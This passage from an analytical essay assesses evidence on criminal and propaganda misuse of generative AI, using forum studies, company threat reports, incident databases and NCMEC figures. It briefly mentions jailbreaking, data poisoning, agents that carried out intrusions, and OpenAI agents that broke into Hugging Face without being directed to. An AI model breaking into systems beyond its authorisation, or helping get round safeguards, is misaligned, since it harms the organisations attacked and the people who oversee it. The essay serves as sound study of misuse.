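Real-time output has not clearly changed who this fraud targets. The Arup employee had the same role as many victims of false emails, and fraudsters pose as relatives with or without a cloned voice. The more plausible new targets are organisations that verify identity through a live appearance, such as online lenders and employers who hire remotely. Their checks give fraudsters a fairly direct reason to generate a face or voice live.

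The channel has changed more, from email to video meetings, but the best-documented cases in Hong Kong used recordings. Real-time output contributes least to the scale of fraud. Voice conversion still needs a person for every call, so it can make calls more convincing but doesn't let a gang make more of them. Automated agents could remove that limit, but there is no sign in the FBI's figures that they have.

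This could change if companies asked for a video call instead of accepting payment instructions by email, because fraudsters would then have more reason to pay for live fakes. Calling back on a known number would be a better safeguard, because it reaches the real person however good the fake is. The Arup employee learned of the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain, after the money had gone.

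## Do text generation and tool use create new crimes or speed up old ones?

A face-swapping program does one thing, so a forecaster can at least guess which frauds might need it. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers almost any written request with prose, computer code or advice. A fraudster can use it to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, and a propagandist can use it to write false news stories, so a forecaster who knows only that a product generates text can say very little about how it will be misused. Developers have since added *tool use*, which lets a model run programs, open web pages and act on the results. A model that works through many such steps towards a goal is an *agent*.

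The five parts of the form of misuse help separate new crimes from faster old ones. A model that changes only the scale speeds up an existing crime, but one that brings in a different kind of actor, target, output or channel changes the crime, even if its legal name stays the same.

### Reports before and after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a break in crime statistics at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They combined affordance theory with Toyama's idea of amplification, arguing that harmful affordances appear where a model's capabilities overlap with a criminal's goals, and that the model then magnifies the criminal's intent. They predicted an overall rise in malicious activity.

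Their first dataset comes from AbuseIPDB, a site where system administrators report internet addresses that attack or pester their computers. The site publishes only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel recovered older pages from a web archive and assembled 464,190,074 reports from January 2022 to October 2023. The second contains 281,115 cryptocurrency scams that people reported to the site Chainabuse between January 2021 and October 2023.

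They used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to the counts after it:

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 T_t+\beta_2 D_t+\beta_3 P_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of reports in week $t$, and $T_t$ counts the weeks since the data began. $D_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it, while $P_t$ counts the weeks since the release. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ the weekly trend before the release, $\beta_2$ the sudden jump at the release, and $\beta_3$ the change in the trend afterwards. $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $Y_t$ that the two lines don't explain. The table gives p-values in brackets, each the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true value were zero.

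| Term | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level, $\beta_0$ | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before, $\beta_1$ | +14,110 (0.057) | +4.2 (0.005) |
| Jump at release, $\beta_2$ | +1,120,000 (<0.001) | +722 (<0.001) |
| Change in trend, $\beta_3$ | −16,670 (0.079) | +10.2 (0.044) |
| Variation explained | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Both jumps are large. The AbuseIPDB jump added roughly 24% to the fitted line, which had reached about 4.6 million reports a week by late November 2022. The Chainabuse jump added 76% to a line that had reached about 950 scams a week by then.

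The evidence for a continuing rise in cryptocurrency scams is weaker than the evidence for the jump. Luu and Samuel ran a second model that accounts for similarity between neighbouring weeks and controls for the price of Bitcoin. The jump remained, at about 700 scams a week, though with a wide 95% range of 58 to 1,342. The change in trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The larger problem is that the method can date a change but can't identify its cause. Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but the only one they used was the Bitcoin price. A suitable control might be reports of password guessing by old automated scripts, which gain little from a chatbot. If those reports also jumped by 24%, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause of the AbuseIPDB result. Another check would be to refit the lines as if ChatGPT had come out in August 2022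 or March 2023. Similar jumps at those false dates would suggest that the jump at the real date was not unusual.

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT appeared. Thieves could approach its many anxious customers with offers to recover their money, and controlling for the Bitcoin price would capture only part of that effect. Counts of reports also depend on who is reporting. Organisations can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new contributors could raise the total even if attacks did not increase.

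Even if ChatGPT did cause the jumps, these data couldn't show whether it created new crimes or amplified old ones, because we would expect more reports in either case.

### What people on crime forums do with chatbots

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what criminals and would-be criminals write to one another, and described two extreme possibilities. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents become so capable that one person can use them to do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", people use chatbots to write code and handle routine tasks, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

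The researchers searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million underground forum posts for AI-related terms and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software grouped these into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of them as being about AI. Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

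They sampled 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, with half of those spread across the topics, and used a language model to pick the other 2,603. About four in five of the model's picks were relevant, but it almost always failed at finer sorting, such as identifying threads where AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier. It also picked mostly long discussions about coding with AI. Other uses were much more common in the random samples, so relying on the model alone would have exaggerated the role of coding.

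In 2023, forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as free of safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but hardly any accounts of success. The apparent developers of one product left the market, admitting that anybody could get similar or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. From late 2024, users complained that ways around the mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and stopped working within days. Many turned to older open models, which were slower and less useful.

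Chatbots helped people who could already program, mostly with ordinary tasks that had little to do with crime. Novices got more from the ready-made scripts that had circulated on the forums for years. Writing code seldom held cybercrime businesses back, and Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw.

The chatbots had a clearer effect on schemes that already relied on volume. Users generated blogs to attract advertising money, sold hastily assembled e-books and ran more fake social media accounts. Many of these schemes earned a few hundred dollars a week at most and still took a lot of human editing. In romance fraud, one seller wrote in early 2025 about answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, holding a video call with a live deepfake. This is one person's boast, but it is more direct evidence of live fakes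 in romance fraud than the FBI's figures.

AI has also cost some criminals money. People who ran spam websites blamed Google's AI summaries for a fall in visitors, and responded by producing even more pages. Some romance fraudsters thought potential victims were now turning to chatbots for company. The closest thing to a new crime was an attempt to influence what chatbots recommend by planting material on sites such as Reddit, but this closely resembles the older practice of manipulating search results.

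Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Coding with Claude had become routine on the forums, as it had in legitimate companies, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. People used agents mainly for dull administrative work and running fake accounts. Some fraudsters had begun selling fake access to Claude itself.

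The main weakness of this evidence is that anyone can join these forums, and serious gangs may discuss their methods elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, people would be selling guides and services based on them, as they have with earlier inventions. This is a good argument about widespread use, but a weaker one about a small group that profits from a method and has good reason to keep it secret.

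Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern on Dread, a discussion site on the dark web. They divided fraud into six stages and matched these to nine communities, which had 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments up to January 2026. Generative AI had spread widely in the communities where people learn hacking, obtain stolen card details and exchange techniques, but hardly at all in those for forging identities, attacking banks and laundering money.

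The communities for the last three stages produced only about a tenth of the posts. This is surprising for forged identities, because a forecaster who knew that image models can write legible text and alter documents would probably have expected forgers to be among the first to adopt them. However, Sundriyal and colleagues measured discussion, and forgers who use these models may have little reason to describe their methods.

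### Influence operations and their audiences

Propagandists who work for governments are less likely to discuss their methods on a public forum, but some have used ChatGPT, and OpenAI can read what they typed. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the campaigns it had found. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

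The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, had more success. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America, and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The available evidence suggests that the centre's local employees didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material was the employees' own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on its impact scale, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted.

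The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make campaign material. They did, however, have it forge documents that they could pass off as leaks and write scripts for them to record, and some of this material later appeared online. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators' own reports of success are less reliable because they were writing to impress a boss. But those reports gave investigators unusually good evidence, and as Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, they helped connect Russia with campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it.

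The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft pitches to editors and internal reports. They also had it write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, replies or views.

The Iranian campaign therefore allows a small comparison between two uses of the same tool. The comments relied most on the model's ability to produce text in bulk, and they got almost no attention. The articles appeared at a rate of six or seven a month, counting republished ones, which a single human writer could manage. Yet one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. Few of those followers may have read the articles, but the articles reached whatever readers they had because editors believed the invented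 journalists were real.

OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Reach grew between the campaigns of 2024 and the Russian one of 2026, but the growth seems to have come more from the front organisation and its staff than from generated text. The forged documents are the main reason to doubt this. Forgery is an old practice, but a model that writes fluent Spanish would make it much easier for operators who work in Russian.

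A campaign that needs only a respectable-looking website can fill it with copied articles instead of generated ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the institute's articles. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators sampled had been copied from elsewhere online.

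A Chinese campaign against American data centres had little success, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). It tried to exploit existing worries about electricity prices, but OpenAI found no sign that it spread much beyond its own accounts. A related campaign targeted OpenAI itself, so the company had a stake in the assessment.

### What each company can see

Most of the crimes in OpenAI's lists of cases were already familiar in 2020. The ten case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) include fraudulent job applications, hacking, a scam and several influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds romance scams. Google similarly reported in January 2025 that hackers working for governments used its Gemini model for research, fixing code and writing, and were becoming more productive without gaining new abilities.

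These reports describe cases the companies chose to publish. They don't give the total number of abusers or the share the companies caught, so they can't be used to calculate whether misuse is rising. A company also sees only what people do with its own products. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and asked it about automating further work through DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could see the question but not anything the operators later did with DeepSeek. It also learned from a report by Anthropic that the people behind one influence operation it had shut down were linked to another that had used Anthropic's models.

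Forum researchers can observe people who use any model, including one on a home computer, but only if those people discuss it in public. Both forum researchers and AI companies would miss a skilled group that runs an open model and keeps to itself. Incentives may also distort the published record. An AI company benefits from reporting that its product added little to a campaign, while security firms, as Hughes and colleagues point out, have reasons to present small experiments as a major threat.

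### Agents that break into computers

A model that can use tools can do some of a hacker's work instead of advising on it. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money to keep it private. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same agent to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

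Hughes and colleagues stress that, by Anthropic's own account, the spies had not invented new methods. The agent mostly coordinated ordinary open-source hacking tools so the group could attack more targets. They also cite a rebuttal based on a high failure rate and doubts that the reported efficiency gains made much difference.

A high failure rate need not make agents useless, because what matters to the attackers is how much human time each successful intrusion takes. Suppose that an attempt takes $h$ hours of work, an agent does a share $a$ of it, and a fraction $s$ of attempts succeed. The human time for each success is then

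$$\frac{h(1-a)}{s}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a team that spends 100 hours on each attempt and succeeds one time in five needs an average of 500 hours for each success. If an agent does 90% of the work but succeeds only half as often, the team needs 100 hours of its own work for each success. The advantage disappears if the agent's success rate falls to one in 50. This calculation leaves out the cost of computing and the risk that clumsy attempts will alert the defenders, so the real advantage would be smaller.

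On this evidence, the espionage campaign was an old crime carried out by fewer people, since spies were already breaking into companies and governments to steal information. The extortion case is closer to the border between old and new, because Anthropic thought the criminal had done alone what would normally take a team. If agents let people without a team or much skill attack many organisations, the kind of people committing the crime will have changed, as well as its scale.

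Up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw little sign of that among ordinary forum users. They found no market for agents that run criminal servers or move stolen money, though they would have expected one if AI that could do a whole gang's work were on sale. But they attribute this partly to safeguards getting in the way, and safeguards protect only models that a company controls.

Agents can also now do more than forum users have managed with them, as the Hugging Face break-in and the Critical cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's Astra show. The break-in was not misuse, because nobody had directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but it suggests that the lack of amateur intrusions among forum users depends less on the limits of the technology than on who has access to it. If an open model reaches that level, the first sign of a new kind of crime would probably be successful intrusions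 by people with no earlier record of hacking.

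## Do forecasts match the record of misuse?

The record of misuse comes from news stories, company reports and complaint files, all of which miss a great deal. Fake political videos, for example, may seem to dominate misuse partly because journalists like to write about them. These gaps limit how well anyone can check whether old forecasts came true or spot the first computer break-ins by people with no history of hacking.

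### What 191 reported cases contained

Marchal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built an early collection of generative AI misuse cases. They searched by hand and with a tool that gathers material from millions of sources, including social media, blogs and news sites. After removing duplicates, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Two researchers read each case and recorded the abuser's tactics and, where the coverage allowed, the goal.

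Their taxonomy separates tactics that exploit a model's ordinary capabilities from attacks on the model itself. The first group has ten tactics, including impersonation, inventing fake people ("sockpuppeting"), and mass-producing content ("scaling and amplification"). The second includes jailbreaking, which removes a model's restrictions, and poisoning, which corrupts its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited ordinary capabilities, and most needed little technical skill. Almost all the attacks on models were researchers' demonstrations. Only two were real-world attacks, one to stop unauthorised copying of artists' work and the other to offer an uncensored chatbot.

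Marchal and colleagues also recorded the type of output behind each tactic. A single case can appear several times in these counts.

| What the abuser did | Audio | Video | Text | Image | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated a real person | 28 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 56 |
| Invented fake people | 7 | 6 | 18 | 17 | 48 |
| Mass-produced content | 4 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 44 |
| Falsified evidence | 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 34 |
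| Made non-consensual intimate imagery | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Altered or borrowed a likeness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| All tactics | 51 | 43 | 78 | 86 | 258 |

These counts allow a rough test of how well a model's type of output predicts the tactic used in its misuse. A forecaster who guessed "impersonation" for every entry would be right 56 times out of 258, or 22%. One who knew the output type and guessed the most common tactic for that type would be right 90 times, or 35%. All 34 extra correct guesses come from text and images, because impersonation is already the most common tactic for audio and video. The guesses are still most reliable for audio, where impersonation makes up more than half the entries, and least reliable for images, which abusers use in many ways. The 35% figure slightly overstates the forecaster's accuracy, because the forecaster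 learns the most common tactics from the same cases used to test the guesses.

The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%), fraud (18%), research (15%) and harassment (6%). Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of cases, but they calculated them from 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal, so a case with three tactics counts three times. Intimate imagery appears in 22 pairings, 11 with profit and 8 with harassment. The profit-driven uses include the trade in celebrity videos and paid undressing services, which a forecaster who expected only personal grudges behind fake nudes would have missed.

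### Larger collections from the same kind of source

Later collections are much bigger. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) gathers 1,126 incidents involving generative AI from news outlets, existing databases, official disclosures and academic papers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents from the AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD compiles from global news. It used Claude models to sort the incidents and identify the companies that made and deployed each system, then compared the main model's labels with a person's on 100 incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), which draws on news in many languages, describes earlier collections as too small and too often compiled by hand for continuous monitoring.

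The researchers have automated much of the work, but they still depend heavily on the press. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the OECD monitor and two other leading collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, all record incidents reported in the news media.

Each project also has its own categories and inclusion rules, so comparing its totals with those of Marchal and colleagues can't show whether fraud has overtaken propaganda. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) shows how much these rules matter. It found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures in 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025, yet it also calls misuse the most prevalent threat for generative AI. Both statements may be true, since the 133 incidents probably included many systems that aren't generative.

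The clearest change since 2024 is in what users can give a model as input. Most of the cases Marchal and colleagues found involved models that took text prompts. They expected models that accept images and video to bring new patterns of misuse, but did not say what those patterns would be. The large number of edited photographs on X confirmed their expectation.

### What the news leaves out

Journalists choose stories that will interest readers, which distorts any count based on news reports. Suppose that in one year there are 100 deepfake frauds against companies and 100,000 fake nudes of schoolchildren. If the press covers one in 10 of the frauds and one in 10,000 of the fake nudes, a database built from the coverage will contain ten of each, even though the fake nudes are a thousand times more common. Harassment's 6% share is therefore weak evidence of how common harassment was, especially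 since surveys imply enormous numbers of victims at school.

Journalists never hear about some misuse, such as a successful voice clone, because nobody notices it. Companies may also keep attacks on their systems quiet. Marchal and colleagues suggest an anonymous reporting system like the aviation industry's, in which companies share safety data.

Public reports of misuse often don't identify the model involved. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and most of the reports contained only basic details. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) could link 320 of the database's incidents to the 47 AI companies it studied. To test a forecast about a feature, a researcher also needs to know which product the abuser used and what it allowed.

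Press accounts can also be wrong about which capability a fraud used. Marchal and colleagues included the Arup fraud as a case in which scammers impersonated colleagues on a video call, but Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had played a recording. A test of forecasts about live deepfakes that counted this case would include a fraud that apparently didn't need them.

No incident database includes a count of all uses of generative AI, so none can give a rate of misuse. If recorded cases double while the number of users triples, recorded cases per user fall by a third, even though the total has risen.

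Developers' records have some of the detail that news reports usually lack, such as whom a scam targeted and how it reached them. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that one network it had caught often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. This was a "pig butchering" scam, in which fraudsters build up a victim's trust before taking their money. But OpenAI knows only about the cases it catches, and it chooses which of those to publish.

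### A count of abuse reports that mostly counted something else

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation from online companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The increase may reflect rapid growth in abusers' use of image generators.

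In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI", 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and a US Senate press release treated the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that this reading is wrong because the reporting form had only one "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for several different reasons. In January 2026, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material.

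Amazon had been checking pictures collected for training its models against a database of known abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes the company as saying that about 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary training data". Amazon had set its scanner to report doubtful matches, so a high percentage were false positives. The reports therefore reflect Amazon's scanning more than what abusers did.

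NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the full year.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| A user applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| A user uploading a file and writing a prompt to make abuse material | 30,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
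| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| AI's role unknown | 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, probably because NCMEC rounded most of them down. Without Amazon, roughly 400,000 reports remain, six times the 2024 total instead of 22 times. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the 2024 total may include the company's reports. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if it ticked the same box on all of them, they made up 46% of the 67,000.

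Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very low in volume. NCMEC's March breakdown complicates this. Only 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed such material, but another 175,000 concerned users who put existing files into AI tools. The second group makes up 95% of the reports in which a user's conduct is known. That share may partly reflect which offences are easiest to detect, because companies can automatically recognise a known file by its digital fingerprint, whereas a newly generated picture has no match. It may therefore overstate how much accepting uploads matters compared with other features.

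NCMEC's staff also label the material itself, and between January 2023 and December 2025 they classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted material had marked about 11,000. Like the IWF's counts, the staff's labels are based on analysts' assessments, so Amazon's scanning could not inflate them in the same way. That makes them a better test of a predicted surge in AI-made abuse images than the 1.5 million figure.

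### Four forecasts made in advance

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They reasoned that because AI systems are cheap to copy and run, more people could carry out familiar attacks, more often and against targets previously not worth the effort. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that would be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Their scenarios included phishing emails in the style of the victim's friends, fake videos of national leaders and personalised propaganda in swing districts. They offered these as illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

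As predicted, impersonation and the manipulation of opinion were the most common misuses when Marchal and colleagues examined press reports five years later. The scam aimed at doctors who play golf also fits the forecast of finely targeted attacks. Brundage and colleagues' prediction that attacks on AI systems' own weaknesses would become typical was less accurate, at least up to early 2024, when Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research.

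Face-swapped pornography appeared in late 2017, while they were writing, and they discussed it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video and as an example of content that websites cracked down on. Their argument that attacks would take less effort implied that abuse would reach people whom attackers had not thought worth targeting, as later happened to schoolgirls. They identified the right mechanism but applied it mainly to fraud, politics and security.

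In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned of misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI then released four versions of increasing size over nine months while watching for abuse.

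Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divided potential abusers into curious or ideological people with little skill, programmers able to build a malicious tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On public forums they found talk of misuse but no direct misuse, and the talk had died down by May. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than they had thought. They warned that somebody would eventually offer a simple public service for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology, but said it was hard to predict when.

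OpenAI opened such a service to developers in June 2020, with its own limits on use. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors, and that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". Staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but they also encountered advertisements for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen spam, which was on the 2019 list, but had underestimated its importance.

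OpenAI's forecast about length was also wrong. OpenAI had limited how much text the model would produce, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to see short posts that boost misleading content as the greater danger. The Iranian campaign of 2025 and 2026 doesn't fit that revised forecast well either, because its generated comments attracted almost no attention while its longer articles got into real outlets.

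*'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) describes a University College London study in which experts ranked possible AI crimes over the following 15 years, considering the harm to victims, the criminal's gain, and how easy each crime would be to commit and how hard to stop. Fake audio and video came first. That choice looks sound, but the experts ranked crimes by how concerning they were rather than how often they expected them to occur, so even a complete count of cases could not prove the ranking wrong. The 15-year period also runs until 2035.

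OpenAI's 2022 risk document for DALL·E 2, which listed edited photographs as a concern, was the only one of the four forecasts that covered a specific image product.

In the table below, "no commitment" means that no outcome could have contradicted the forecast on that point. For the 2020 study, the marks apply only to the ranking.

| Forecast | Target | Actor | Output | Channel | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
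| Malicious use of AI, 2018 | Partly right: leaders, voters and employees, but not classmates | Partly right: states, gangs and less skilled attackers, but not acquaintances | Mostly right: fake voices, videos and text, with sexual images only in passing | Right for fraud and propaganda: email, social media and video calls | Partly right: cheaper, tailored attacks came, but few attacks on AI systems |
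| GPT-2, 2019 | No commitment beyond "others online" | Partly right: correctly judged low-skilled abusers a later threat | Right list, wrong priorities | Right: social media, email and, later, easy public services | Too early: minimal misuse in 2019, hundreds of actors by 2022 |
| Expert ranking, 2020 | No commitment | No commitment | Right so far | No commitment | No commitment: ranked by concern |
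| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Right: people in supplied photographs | Partly right: foresaw imitators, but mainly guarded against its own users | Right: altered photographs and explicit pictures | No commitment in the six headings | Direction only: editing became quicker and easier |

Another reader could reasonably change several of these marks. The forecasts did best on output, which follows most directly from what a model does. They did worse on scale, and only the DALL·E 2 document was right about ordinary people as targets. That document examined a specific feature, but it also came after DeepNude and the Telegram bot had shown whom people would target, so we can't tell how much of its success came from studying the feature and how much from knowing the precedents.

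### Hindsight and vague wording

OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses included "impersonate others online", which could describe the Biden robocall, a fake dating profile, a cloned chief executive or a parody account. The list also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which covers everything else. Such wording is honest, but it is too broad to score against the record of misuse.

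Most of these documents describe what people "could" do. To score a forecast, a reader needs a probability. Weather forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ that a forecaster gave to event $i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If "could" means about 50%, a document full of "could" also scores about 0.25, however many of its warnings come true.

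The record of misuse can also include forecasts. The AI Incident Database's entry for DALL·E 2 includes OpenAI's risk document, which warns about deceptive content. A researcher who counted entries to check whether that warning came true would be counting the warning too.

Crime statistics have a different limitation because they miss misuse that is not yet a crime. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* points out that the legal definition of crime is backward-looking, since an act must be known and prevalent before lawmakers can criminalise it. Police figures are therefore much better for checking a forecast of more fraud than a forecast of an act with no legal name. For several years, many places had no specific offence for fake nudes of adults.

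Researchers could guard against hindsight bias by not telling raters which product each forecast was written for. Raters would read a description of what happened after a product's launch, along with the real forecast for that product and several written for other products. If they can't tell which forecast is the real one, it is too vague to count as a success.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin with a dated forecast, written when a company launches a feature, that gives a predicted outcome, a probability and a deadline for each aspect of the form misuse will take. For a new photo-editing button on a social network, one entry might be "70% chance that, within three months, most sexualised edits will show people who are not public figures." Supporters of the demand view could add their own forecast, perhaps that most of the abusers will already have used nudification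 apps. Researchers could then check the points on which the forecasts differ.

Testing a forecast also requires a similar product without the feature. The comparison between versions of Stable Diffusion came close, but nobody had published a dated forecast to test, and the versions differed in more than their filtering. The Grok surge had precise dates and several counts, but researchers had no rival product whose output they could sample in the same way.

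Researchers would also have to count misuse by the same method before and after the launch. In a hypothetical study, they might randomly sample 20,000 image posts from each of two networks in each period and count the sexualised edits of real people.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that adds the button | 40 | 280 | +240 |
| Similar network without it | 40 | 100 | +60 |

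The second network's rise might come from news coverage or better models, which affect both. If $F$ is the count on the network with the feature, $C$ the count on the comparison network, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after, the estimated effect is

$$(F_1-F_0)-(C_1-C_0)=240-60=180 .$$

The button would account for about 180 extra abusive edits per 20,000 posts. For random counts, the margin of error is about twice the square root of the sum of all four counts, or 43, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. Coders who didn't know which network a picture came from could then classify the targets, which would also test the forecast about private people.

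The comparison could still mislead if abusers left the second network for the one with the button. The second network's count would fall, and the button would seem to have created abuse that had only moved, so researchers should also watch forums and complaint lines elsewhere. Counting public posts would miss pictures that people make and keep in private, so the company would need to let outside researchers examine samples of its logs. Repeated surveys of victims could help measure misuse of models that people run at home.

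A company could produce a better comparison by introducing a feature in some randomly chosen countries before others. Choosing individual users at random would work less well on a site like X, because people without the feature would see what others had made and might ask for the same thing in a reply. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 partly followed this design, but each stage offered a larger model to everyone, so there was no comparison group.

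Companies have a legal reason to avoid dated forecasts with probabilities. Under the EU's rules on intimate imagery, a company may be liable for abuse that was reasonably foreseeable, and a forecast that gave the abuse a high probability would be strong evidence that the company had foreseen it. Its lawyers would probably prefer to say only that the abuse could happen. Outside researchers don't have that problem and could write forecasts from a product's public description on launch day, though they would know less than the company about how readily the product refuses requests.
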